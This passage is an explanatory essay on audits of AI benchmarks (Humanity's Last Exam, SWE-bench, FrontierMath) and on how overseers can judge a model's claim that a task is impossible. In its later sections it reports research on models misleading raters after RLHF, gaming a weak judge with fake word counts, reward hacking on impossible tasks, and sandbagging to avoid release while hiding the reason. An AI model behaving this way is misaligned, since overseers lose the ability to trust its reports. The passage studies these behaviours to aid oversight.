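The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The official answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips run the two steps with slightly different routines. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the whole set, corrected the answer to 1. Until then, a model that answered 1 was marked wrong, although it had no reason to object to the question.

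A chemistry question in the same set really was impossible, like the problem with Olivia's 30 points. It described a complex of three protein molecules and three lipid (fat) molecules, but the masses it gave could not add up to the stated total. In Zhai and colleagues' repaired version, the complex weighs 101,553 daltons and each lipid 1,501, so each protein weighs (101,553 − 3 × 1,501) / 3 = 32,350 daltons.

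In coding benchmarks, the fault is often in the tests. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report and the project's code, then runs hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task about a function called `nthroot_mod`. Given *a*, *n* and *p*, the function should find every *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. According to the bug report, it misses the root *x* = 0 when *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17. The report is right, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17. The fix is to include 0 whenever *p* divides *a*.

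A model that makes exactly this fix fails the task. The developers' own change dealt with three bug reports, and the model is given only one of them. Their change also made the function work when *p* is not prime. With *p* = 8 and *n* = 2, for example, 1, 3, 5 and 7 are all square roots of 1. The hidden tests cover all three bug reports, and OpenAI often saw models fix the bug they had been told about and then fail the tests for the other two. The bug report is sound, so a model has no flaw to notice. To pass, a solver would have to guess or remember the other two fixes. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, agents could usually read the contradictory tests.

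Most audits combine these faults into a single percentage, but Zhai and colleagues judged each question's statement, answer and written rationale separately. Among the questions that failed their first check, more than 92% of the statements in mathematics and in biology and medicine were valid, but 37% of the answers in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine were wrong. So in those subjects, wrong answer keys were much more common than impossible questions. The results for physics were less clear because the auditors could confirm only 30% of the statements and labelled most of the others uncertain rather than wrong.

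The audit approved 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many repairs changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score, so these counts don't show that almost three quarters of the questions were broken. Seven models gained 30 to 40 points on the questions whose statement or answer had changed, but only 8 to 12 points across all text-only questions. Those gains imply that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a changed statement or answer.

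### How the faults got past reviewers

The people who first screened SWE-bench were looking for these faults. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of them. OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers on each. They rated how serious any fault was from 0 to 3, and OpenAI removed a task if even one developer gave it a 2 or more. In one task, a user reported that a setting had no effect, but the hidden tests required a warning in the exact words that the project's developers had agreed on in a later discussion that the model couldn't see.

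This screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, including some that OpenAI expected were sound. About 540 remained, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified.

Serious faults still got through. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function with a particular name. In 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, as in the `nthroot_mod` task. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

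At least 16% of SWE-bench Verified was therefore flawed, even though three developers had examined each task and none had reported a serious problem. They may have overlooked some faults and considered others minor. The later engineers had the advantage of working on tasks that a strong model kept failing, although OpenAI doesn't say whether they saw its failed attempts.

Mathematicians also underestimated the errors in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, many of which take a specialist hours or days. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the institute's original estimate that 7% of the problems had a fatal ambiguity, a wrong answer or a broken checking program. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that it had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems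 and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these errors "small but critical" and doesn't separate wrong answers from faulty problem statements. There were probably both kinds, since the new version changed both problem statements and answer-checking procedures, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. It is unclear how many of the 147 problems were impossible as posed.

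The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Their approval is therefore weak evidence of what experts can find when they try. FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified are better evidence, because their reviewers were looking for errors.

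### Who or what found them

In both audits of SWE-bench Verified, people found the faults in the tasks. In the second audit, they used o3's failures to decide which tasks to check, but o3 had not objected to those tasks.

Models played a larger part in auditing the other benchmarks. FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam with its literature-search agent, Crow, and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. Whether the rest were correct depended on interpretation. Neither Ríos nor The Decoder says which faults Crow found and which the experts found.

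For HLE-Verified, outside experts screened every question, several models attempted each one eight times, and internal experts made the decision. If strong models repeatedly failed a question, the experts could examine it again. Zhai and colleagues don't report how many faults were found this way.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. It doesn't name the model or describe how much people contributed to the flags. The final figure was 42%, so either the human reviewers found more errors or the AI-assisted review continued.

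| Benchmark and audit | Problems examined | What directed attention to a problem | Who made the final decision | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 at random | Nothing beforehand | Three developers each | 68.3% removed |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | 138 of 500 | Repeated failures by o3 | At least six engineers each, then another team | 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, 2026 | 731, of which 286 closely | An automated filter | A researcher using agents; separately, five engineers each | 27.4%; 34.1% |
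| FrontierMath, 2026 | 350 | An AI-assisted review | Human reviewers | 42% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, FutureHouse, 2025 | 321 | An agent and experts | Not reported separately | About 30% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, HLE-Verified, 2026 | 2,500 | Experts and models' attempts | Internal experts | About a quarter (text-only questions) |

The percentages are not comparable, because the auditors chose their problems differently and counted different faults.

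### Agents and engineers on the same coding tasks

SWE-bench Pro provides the closest comparison of how well models and experts find faults. A program draws the benchmark's tasks from the history of software projects, so they are weaker evidence of what expert reviewers overlook. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter analysed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two parallel reviews.

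In one review, AI agents inspected each project's code, ran tests and studied the failed attempts. They did this several times, and then a researcher read their summaries and decided which tasks were broken. In the other review, five software engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution, then looked at the automated analysis before assigning a final label.

The engineers called 249 tasks broken, and the agents and the researcher called 200 broken. Much of the difference comes from lenient tests that accept an incomplete fix, which make a score unreliable but don't make a task impossible. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agent review chose them in 4.1% (about 30). If each task had one main fault, leaving these out reduces the totals to about 180 for the engineers and 170 for the agent review.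 The two reviews therefore found similar numbers of tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, though they may not have chosen the same tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by someone who independently audited the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. The top of that range is close to both of these totals, 25% and 23% of the benchmark.

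The comparison doesn't show that agents working alone are as good as engineers. A researcher made the final decision in the agent review, and the engineers could see the automated analysis before making theirs. The comparison also covered only tasks the filter had chosen. Nobody gave the other 445 the same close review, so it is unknown how many faults the filter missed or whether engineers would have caught them.

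### How often the objections were wrong

The engineers confirmed 87% of the tasks the filter had flagged, and the agents and researcher confirmed 70%. Some of the unconfirmed flags may still have been right, because OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI said only that it believed most of the flags were valid.

A model's disagreement with the official answer is a much less reliable sign that a problem is broken. GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam and 43.3% after Zhai and colleagues' corrections. On net, about 15% of the answers originally marked wrong became right. Across the seven models, this share ranged from 11% to 15%. Most answers that disagreed with the original key were still wrong under the corrected one.

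These figures are rough. The models answered some questions again after they were reworded, and the auditors never settled the 689 uncertain ones. Models also suggested some of the repairs, which could have moved the new answers closer to those models tend to give, although experts made the final choice. Even so, an overseer who treated every disagreement as evidence of a broken question would mostly find the models' own mistakes. The filter for SWE-bench Pro did better, but it used much more evidence than a different answer.

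### Why published benchmarks collect faulty problems

Benchmark makers usually keep the problems that current models can't solve, which easily lets faulty ones through, as with SOOHAK. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key. If models correctly answer 90% of the 950 sound questions, that leaves 95 to keep. The models almost never match a wrong key, so nearly all of the 50 faulty questions stay in. About a third of the finished benchmark is then faulty, compared with 5% of the questions submitted.

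Ríos attributes the high error rate in Humanity's Last Exam to this kind of selection. Zhai and colleagues' results fit this explanation. All seven models scored higher on the repaired questions than on the full set (52% against 43% for GPT-5.2), as expected if many had been fairly easy questions with wrong answers. Using models to help with the repairs could also have contributed. Either way, a 30% error rate in a published benchmark doesn't measure how often experts write faulty questions.

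Faulty problems can also be mistaken for a limit on what models can do. Before the FrontierMath corrections, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of the problems, even with repeated attempts. Some of the remaining 30% were probably broken rather than too hard. After the corrections, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. It also found that scores rose for all models, while their ranking changed little.

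Selecting problems by models' failures also distorts the audits. OpenAI examined only the 138 tasks that o3 struggled with, so its figure of 59.4% can't be applied to the other 362. Some of those could be broken too, because a model can pass a broken task from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and an audit that began with GPT-5.2's failures would have missed them all. In one, the hidden tests required a new option named `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that this option had appeared in the software around that time. OpenAI treats such successes as a sign that the model had seen the material in training.

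### What the audits show about the judgement gap

Models now help find flaws that experts missed. FrontierMath is the best evidence. Mathematicians vetted its problems and estimated that 7% were faulty, but an AI-assisted review later flagged about a third. OpenAI also says that better models have made it practical to look for flaws that were once too expensive to find at scale. But the later auditors often had more time than the original reviewers, as well as models' attempts to study and good reason to suspect particular problems. This partly explains why they found flaws that the original reviewers missed.

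No audit provides the data needed to calculate *d′* for both models and experts. That would require models and experts to judge the same random sample of problems separately, without being told which ones looked suspicious, and somebody else to establish which were faulty. The existing results suggest that experts working with models catch many faults that earlier reviewers missed. They don't show that a model alone judges problems better than an expert with the same time and tools.

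The audit results also provide little evidence of what models notice while taking a test, because the auditors asked the models to look for faults. A model taking FrontierMath has to submit an answer of a specified type. Epoch AI gives 0 points for a wrong answer or no answer, so a model that spots a missing assumption earns no points for pointing it out.

Models taking Humanity's Last Exam state how confident they are in each answer. On questions with a faulty statement, Zhai and colleagues found that average confidence was 2 to 11 percentage points lower before the repair than after it. The models may have detected faults in some of these questions, or the repaired versions may have been easier. A difference this small would make confidence a poor way to identify individual broken questions, though it might help auditors decide which ones to check first.

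## Overseeing tasks whose solvability people cannot judge

The auditors of FrontierMath and SWE-bench could eventually tell which problems were broken because people with enough time and skill could check them. On harder work, nobody may be able to tell whether a task has a solution, so there may be no reliable labels for training a model or grading its verdicts. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting true answers from a model without such labels. They named three obstacles: impossible tasks, features of a text that stand out more to the model than whether the text is true, and training sets that contain almost only correct or almost only incorrect examples.

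### Getting answers without labels

Each method gives a claim a truth score, using a raw model that has had no assistant training. The team compared three families of method:

- **Prompting** compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "true" and "false" as the next word. In a bootstrapped version, the model labels a set of examples, receives those labels in its next prompt, and labels the examples again over several rounds.
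- **Unsupervised probes** look for a direction in the model's activations, like the probes described earlier, but without labelled examples. The team adds "Yes" to a claim, then "No", and looks for a direction that separates the two versions. One such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), favours a direction on which the two versions get opposite and confident scores.
- **Easy-to-hard training** fits a probe to labelled claims that anyone can check, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it also works on harder claims.

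For the test of impossible tasks, the team mixed proposed solutions to school word problems with political claims, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to the political claims.

The team used two measures. The AUC on the word problems shows how well a method ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones. Relative confidence shows how much of the variation in all the scores comes from the word problems:

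$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 V_M}{\tfrac12 V_M + \tfrac12 V_P + \tfrac14(\mu_M-\mu_P)^2}$$

Here *V* is the variance of the scores, μ is their average, and *M* and *P* stand for mathematics and politics. Relative confidence is 100% if every political claim scores exactly at the mathematics average, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same average and spread. It falls below 50% if a method puts the two subjects at opposite ends of the scale.

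With Llama 3.1 70B, some methods reached an AUC above 0.8 on the word problems, but none reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the political and mathematical scores have the same average, 60% means that the political scores spread about 82% as widely as the mathematical ones. So either the methods were nearly as definite about gun rights as about arithmetic, or their average scores for the two subjects differed.

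CCS made the second mistake, scoring claims by subject instead of truth. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the word problems well but was overconfident about political claims. It labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to the team's shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). Combining several probes, or mixing unsupervised and easy-to-hard training, helped only in some cases. A probe trained with full labels, including a middle value for political claims, did well on both measures, though it could have done so by recognising political vocabulary.

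### Opinions are a poor substitute for impossible tasks

A middling score suits an opinion because there is no fact for the model to get right, but an impossible task has a correct verdict. In the 30-point version of Olivia's contest, "Olivia got seven right" is false and "this problem has no solution" is true. A method that scored the first as certainly false and the second as certainly true would be right, but the relative confidence measure would penalise it. Canavan and colleagues' category also includes questions that are merely too hard for the model, which reflect limits in its capability.

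The change of subject is another weakness. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and that some methods sorted the examples by where they came from. Pairing each impossible problem with a similar solvable one would remove that shortcut. The experiment shows that these methods give definite verdicts on questions that have no definite answer, but it can't show whether they would detect a contradiction. Du and Hu addressed that question more directly by trying to find a direction for impossibility without labels, but they had little success.

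The other two obstacles also apply to impossible tasks. Such tasks are usually rare, as malicious commands were in another of the team's tests. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on easy comparisons, which doesn't use those examples, exceeded an AUC of 0.75 at telling malicious command sequences from safe ones. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion one. In a test with word problems, adding that a professor favoured one of two answers lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. An overseer who mentions that a task ought to be solvable might likewise get an answer that reflects their own belief.

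### How far to trust "impossible" and "solved"

Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks are impossible, and a model rejects 90% of the impossible tasks and 2% of the solvable ones. It rejects 90 impossible tasks and 18 solvable ones, so about 83% of its rejections are right. It reports the other 892 tasks as solved, and 10 of these (about 1%) are impossible.

A rejection multiplies the odds that a task is impossible by the rejection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

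$$\text{odds after a rejection} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{rejection rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

In this example, the odds rise 45-fold (90% divided by 2%), from 9 to 1 against to 5 to 1 in favour. The table varies one rate at a time.

| Impossible tasks | Rejection rate | False-alarm rate | Rejections that are right | "Solved" reports on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
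| 10% | 90% | 2% | 83% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 2% | 31% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 90% | 2% | 98% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 50% | 2% | 74% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |

When impossible tasks are rare, most rejections are wrong even if the false-alarm rate is only 2%. The last column depends mainly on how many impossible tasks the model misses, and false alarms hardly affect it. It leaves out solvable tasks that the model got wrong, so the full share of bad "solved" reports would be higher.

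The rates for real models are worse than in this example. If GPT-5's approximate rates on AgentAbstain (70% and 23%) applied to work in which a tenth of the tasks were impossible, about 25% of its rejections would be right. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates (65% and 6%), the figure would be about 55%. (Some AgentAbstain tasks test caution instead of solvability, so these are only rough guides.)

The share of impossible tasks also changes when people give a model only the tasks that an earlier model couldn't do. If the earlier model solved 810 of the 900 solvable tasks and none of the impossible ones, the next model would receive 90 solvable tasks and 100 impossible ones. If it still missed 10% of the impossible tasks, about 10% of its "solved" reports would be for tasks that can't be solved.

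An overseer who can't judge whether a task is solvable can't measure any of these rates on the tasks that matter. Rates measured on easier tasks may not hold for harder ones, because a model's judgement can get worse as tasks get harder, as Qwen3 32B's did on Countdown puzzles.

### When an honest rejection pays

A model trained on human ratings learns from what raters approve, which may differ from what is true. A simplified argument illustrates when such training would reward honesty, but it does not describe how any company trains its models.

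Suppose a model has found that a task is impossible. It can say so or make up an answer, and it earns 1 point if the rater approves and 0 otherwise. Let *r* be the chance that a rater confirms an honest rejection and *a* the chance that a rater accepts a fabricated answer. Honesty earns more only when

$$r > a.$$

A rater who does the algebra in Olivia's contest will confirm that 30 points is impossible and reject "seven". A rater who only skims may approve "seven" and mark an answer that says the score is impossible as unhelpful. Training on those ratings would teach the model to fabricate.

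Deducting a point for each fabrication that a rater catches changes the condition to *r* > 2*a* − 1. If raters accept 65% of fabrications, honest rejections need to succeed only 30% of the time. But raters still have to catch some fabrications for the penalty to apply.

Telling raters to be more accepting of rejections can teach the model to give up on problems it could often solve. Suppose raters approve 70% of all rejections, right or wrong, along with 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. On a solvable problem that the model gets right 40% of the time, trying earns an average of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 points, while giving up earns 0.70. Peng and colleagues avoided this because they knew which of their training problems were unsolvable.

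Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured something close to *a*, the share of wrong answers that people accept. They trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people are likely to approve. People then had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage and ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted an incorrect output.

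| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In the first reading experiment, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. In programming, the trained model's incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same task passed 58.3% of them, but it was easier to read, and evaluators could quickly find its error.

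Every task in the study had a correct answer, and the models had no option to reject one, so the study gives no value for *r*. If people accepted fabricated answers to impossible tasks at similar rates, they would have to confirm honest rejections more than 48% to 70% of the time for honesty to earn more reward than fabrication after training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness, the models misled people far less often, so training does not inevitably make models this misleading.

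Wen and colleagues' study used 7-billion-parameter models and strict time limits, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current models. More recent evidence is indirect. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model was trained to write sentences of set lengths, with a weak model as the judge. The model being trained learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting violations as training went on. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports one practitioner's similar impression from working with frontier models, that the apparent quality of their outputs improves faster than the actual quality, especially where checking is difficult. This isn't a measurement, but it concerns newer models than Wen and colleagues used.

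### Certificates of impossibility

An overseer can sometimes confirm a verdict on a task without repeating the work behind it, by checking a piece of evidence called a certificate. A solution is often its own certificate, because a person can substitute it into the problem and check that it works. To show that no solution exists, someone has to rule out every possible answer, including ones nobody has thought of.

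Sometimes one line is enough. No numbers satisfy both *x* + *y* = 10 and 2*x* + 2*y* = 21, and the certificate is an instruction to double the first equation and subtract it from the second, which leaves 0 = 1. Every system of linear equations without a solution has a certificate of this kind, a list of multipliers that combine the equations into a contradiction. Finding the list may take work, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition. (Olivia's case needs one more step, because 7*c* = 50 has a solution and it just isn't a whole number.)

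Logical conditions can be harder. Suppose a manager must decide whether Ana and Ben work on Monday:

1. At least one of them must work.
2. If Ben works, Ana must work.
3. If Ana works, Ben must work.
4. They can't both work.

Rules 1 and 2 imply that Ana works, and rule 3 then implies that Ben does too, which breaks rule 4. With 50 employees, there are more than a million billion possible rotas for one day. Anyone can check a proposed rota against the rules, but nobody can check every possible rota by hand. Programs called SAT solvers can search for a rota that works and, if there isn't one, write out a chain of deductions that ends in a contradiction. A much simpler program can then check each step. These proofs can be too long for a person to read, so the overseer has to trust the checker. Most complexity theorists suspect that no method could provide a short proof for every impossible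 problem of this kind.

Even a correct proof covers only the formal version of a task. If someone translates Olivia's contest into equations but leaves out the condition that she answered every problem, a score of 30 points becomes possible. An overseer who can't follow the proof may still be able to check that the equations match the request, which is less work.

Many tasks have no formal version, but the model can still give evidence that is easier to check than a bare claim that a task is impossible. The right kind of evidence depends on the flaw in the task.

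| Flaw | Evidence to ask for | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The conflicting statements and the steps from them to the conflict | Whether the user meant both statements literally |
| Missing information | Two sets of facts that fit the task but give different answers | Whether the missing fact is available elsewhere |
| False premise | A reliable source that contradicts it | Whether the source is right |
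| Missing means | The capability needed and the list of available tools | Whether another tool could do the job |

When the point values are left out of the problem about Olivia's contest, we can prove that information is missing by giving two sets of values that both fit her score but lead to different numbers of right answers. It is harder to prove that a missing tool makes a task impossible. Cheng and colleagues' reviewers found ways around the missing tool in some of the tasks they checked.

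A list of failed attempts is the weakest evidence that a task is impossible, because it doesn't rule out untried approaches. The robot that declared solvable tasks impossible is an example of this problem.

### Impossible tasks as a test of honesty

Overseers can also set impossible tasks on purpose. If a model claims to have completed one, they know the claim is false without inspecting the work. Erziev (2025), in *BSBench*, proposes this as a way to catch reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task), and points out that a model that claims success has either made a mistake or hacked the task.

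Erziev's test has 40 questions, 25 of them mathematical. One asks for a program that draws a triangle with sides of 1, 4 and 8, which is impossible, and the certificate is that 1 + 4 is less than 8. Another asks the model to recover an uncommon piece of text from its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code that computers can't practically reverse. This is a capability limit by the definitions used here, because the text exists, anyone who guessed it could confirm the guess immediately, and no proof rules out an undiscovered shortcut.

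Erziev tested models from 2024 and 2025, and responses from all of them often lacked a clear statement that the request was impossible. In a second test, he replaced the correct option in multiple-choice science questions with a meaningless phrase. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on one question mentioned a possible error, but its final answer was still "B".

A model that falsely claims success may be dishonest, or it may have overlooked the flaw in the task, as can happen in ImpossibleBench's one-off tests. An overseer can reduce this doubt by separately asking the model whether the task is possible. If the model then finds the flaw easily, it was able to notice it, although the question itself is a hint. The test also needs matching solvable tasks to detect models that refuse everything.

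The person setting the test also has to be right about which tasks are impossible. Erziev had to rewrite several questions that turned out to be possible as worded, even though they needed only school-level knowledge.

Telling a model not to take shortcuts can lower or raise its rate of improper workarounds. On Anthropic's impossible desktop tasks, such an instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised Opus 4.6's from 24.0% to 31.6%, according to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the tests. A test with a single prompt could therefore misrepresent how a model behaves in ordinary use.

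### Who judges better

The value of these methods depends on whether the person or the model is better at telling impossible tasks from solvable ones.

| | Person judges better | About equal | Model judges better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately impossible tasks | The model may fail because it missed the flaw | The model can usually find the flaw, so a false claim of success is stronger evidence of dishonesty | The model may find an unintended solution or recognise the test |
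| Human labels | Mostly right | Wrong on flaws that both tend to miss | May punish correct rejections |
| "It cannot be done" | The person can check it | A second person or more time may settle it | The person needs a certificate or a relevant track record |

People can still build reliable tests when a model judges solvability better than they do, because making an impossible task can be much easier than recognising one. Someone who blocks a maze, as Peng and colleagues did, knows that it is impossible even if they could never have solved the original. But planted flaws may look different from accidental ones. A model could reject every task with a planted flaw because it recognises the pattern, so a perfect score would be weak evidence about its honesty on other tasks.

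Human labels lose value faster. Humanity's Last Exam marked models wrong for giving the right acceptance rate on the question about speculative decoding. A training set with many labels like that would teach a model to predict people's mistakes. Where people and models are equally good, labels still help if the two make different mistakes, but not if both accept the same faulty problem.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly, and that they need help mainly because there is so much to read. That is plausible for many tool calls and short programs, but less so for research mathematics, where an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath flagged many errors that the original experts had missed. The same model may also find a gap in a specialist proof and still answer a nonsensical word problem that an attentive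 adult would reject.

If a model is better than people at judging whether a task can be done, it could avoid work by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, and then falsely reporting that the task was impossible. An overseer could compare that report with what other models achieve, but this wouldn't help if the others also failed or made the same false claim.

### Finding flaws and owning up

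On a more hopeful view, models can reduce the overseer's work even when they judge solvability better than the overseer does. In recent benchmark audits, models flagged possible faults, and people confirmed many of them. Checking a specific objection is usually easier than searching for every flaw, particularly when the objection comes with a certificate.

Models might also learn to report their own failures. In Barak and colleagues' method, a model answers a request and then writes a "confession" listing what a good answer required and whether its answer complied. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the model's reward for the original answer.

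Barak and colleagues justify this with the same kind of comparison as *r* > *a*. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, cheating is more likely to be rewarded in the original answer. In the confession, lying again would also succeed half the time, so honesty is more likely to be rewarded if the judge can verify an admission more than half the time. An admission should be easy to verify because the model can show exactly how it cheated.

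The sentence-length experiment supports this. The weak judge became worse at spotting violations in the answers, but the confessions it graded became more accurate, eventually reaching nearly 100%. When a confession points to a sentence that should have 12 words, the judge only has to count the words in that sentence. In tests outside the training material, confession training also made models more likely to admit that they had failed a requirement because of bad behaviour.

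The results were worse on a sandbagging test, where models believed that a score above 50% would prevent their release. Models often admitted giving wrong answers but not that they did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these as borderline cases. But an overseer deciding whether to accept "it cannot be done" most needs to know the reason the models left out.

Confessions are also less reliable when a failure comes from confusion. A model that invented an answer to a contradictory problem could admit doing so, but only if it had noticed the contradiction. Confession training therefore addresses whether a model rejects tasks it has recognised as impossible, and wouldn't be expected to make it better at recognising them.

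Honesty training can work without labels for the specific task. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested this in five settings where models gave answers they seemed to know were false. Training on unrelated examples of honest replies raised the average share of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Asking a model whether its own earlier statements were true detected its lies with an average AUC of 0.82 (*d′* of about 1.3), and asking an honesty-trained version raised this to 0.88 (*d′* of about 1.7). Truth probes did worse than these simpler methods.

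Models' self-reports also include false alarms. In one setting, researchers trained a model to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. When they had the model continue the conversation after giving a solution, it labelled 77% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but also 40% of its correct ones. An overseer who trusted every such label would discard many correct solutions.

Sceptics start from cases where the judge can't find the flaw without help. Suppose the judge notices an undisclosed flaw 1% of the time, but misunderstands an honest explanation and marks it wrong 5% of the time. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model does better by staying silent or confessing only to something minor. Making the penalty for a hidden flaw more than five times as large would make honesty the better choice, but nobody can set the penalty correctly without knowing how often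 the judge misses such flaws.

Training may give the same reward to a model that reports whether a task is impossible and a model that reports what a careful person would conclude about it. The two give the same answer, and so get the same reward, on every task that people can judge correctly. They differ only on tasks that people misjudge or can't judge, which is where an overseer most needs the first kind of model. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method's failure could then go unnoticed until it caused serious harm, because the overseer would have no correct answers to compare with.

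Researchers can test part of this by withholding information from the overseer. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, a model follows an encrypted instruction and denies knowing about it, while the researchers hold the key. In a similar test for impossible tasks, researchers could give raters problems they can't judge and withhold the certificates until the model has been trained. The researchers could then check whether the model had learned to report real flaws or only flaws the raters would believe.
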